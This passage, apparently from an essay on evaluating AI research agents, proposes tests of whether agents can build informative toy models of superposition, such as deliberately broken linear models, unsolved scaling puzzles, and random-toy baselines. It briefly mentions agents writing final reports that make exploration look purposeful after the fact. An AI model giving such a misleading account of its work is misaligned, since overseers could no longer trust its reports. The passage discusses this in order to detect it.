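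A smaller test could use a deliberately bad toy model. Without its ReLU, the storage model never puts features into superposition, however sparse they are. Researchers could give an agent this linear version and the facts about polysemantic neurons, then ask it to explain those facts. A weak agent would analyse the network correctly and report that superposition doesn't occur, while a better one would notice that the toy model can't show the effect and would change it. Researchers could build many such tests from known toy models, but an agent that has read the original papers may remember the answers, so they would have to disguise the networks or invent new ones.

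The most convincing test would use an unsolved puzzle. One candidate comes from the work on scaling laws, where the toy model needed an artificial form of weight decay to produce strong superposition, while language models show it without that addition. An agent could look for a toy model that explains the difference. Before running experiments, it would write down what its model omits, why it thinks the omissions are harmless, and what it expects to find in specific language models it hasn't examined. Other people would then check those predictions.

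The written record matters because exploration can easily be made to look purposeful afterwards. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026), which has language models build apparatus in a simulated physical world, bars them from describing an action in their final reports as a test of a question they hadn't raised at the time. The same rule would show whether an agent designing a toy model had noticed a puzzle or had only attached one to a result.

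The test would also need to compare the agent's toys with toys picked at random, as in Liu's plan, using the same amount of computing. If the random toys led to equally good predictions, the agent's choices would have added nothing. Human researchers given the same puzzle and budget would be a harder comparison. The agent would also have to succeed on several puzzles, since one good toy among many attempts could be luck.
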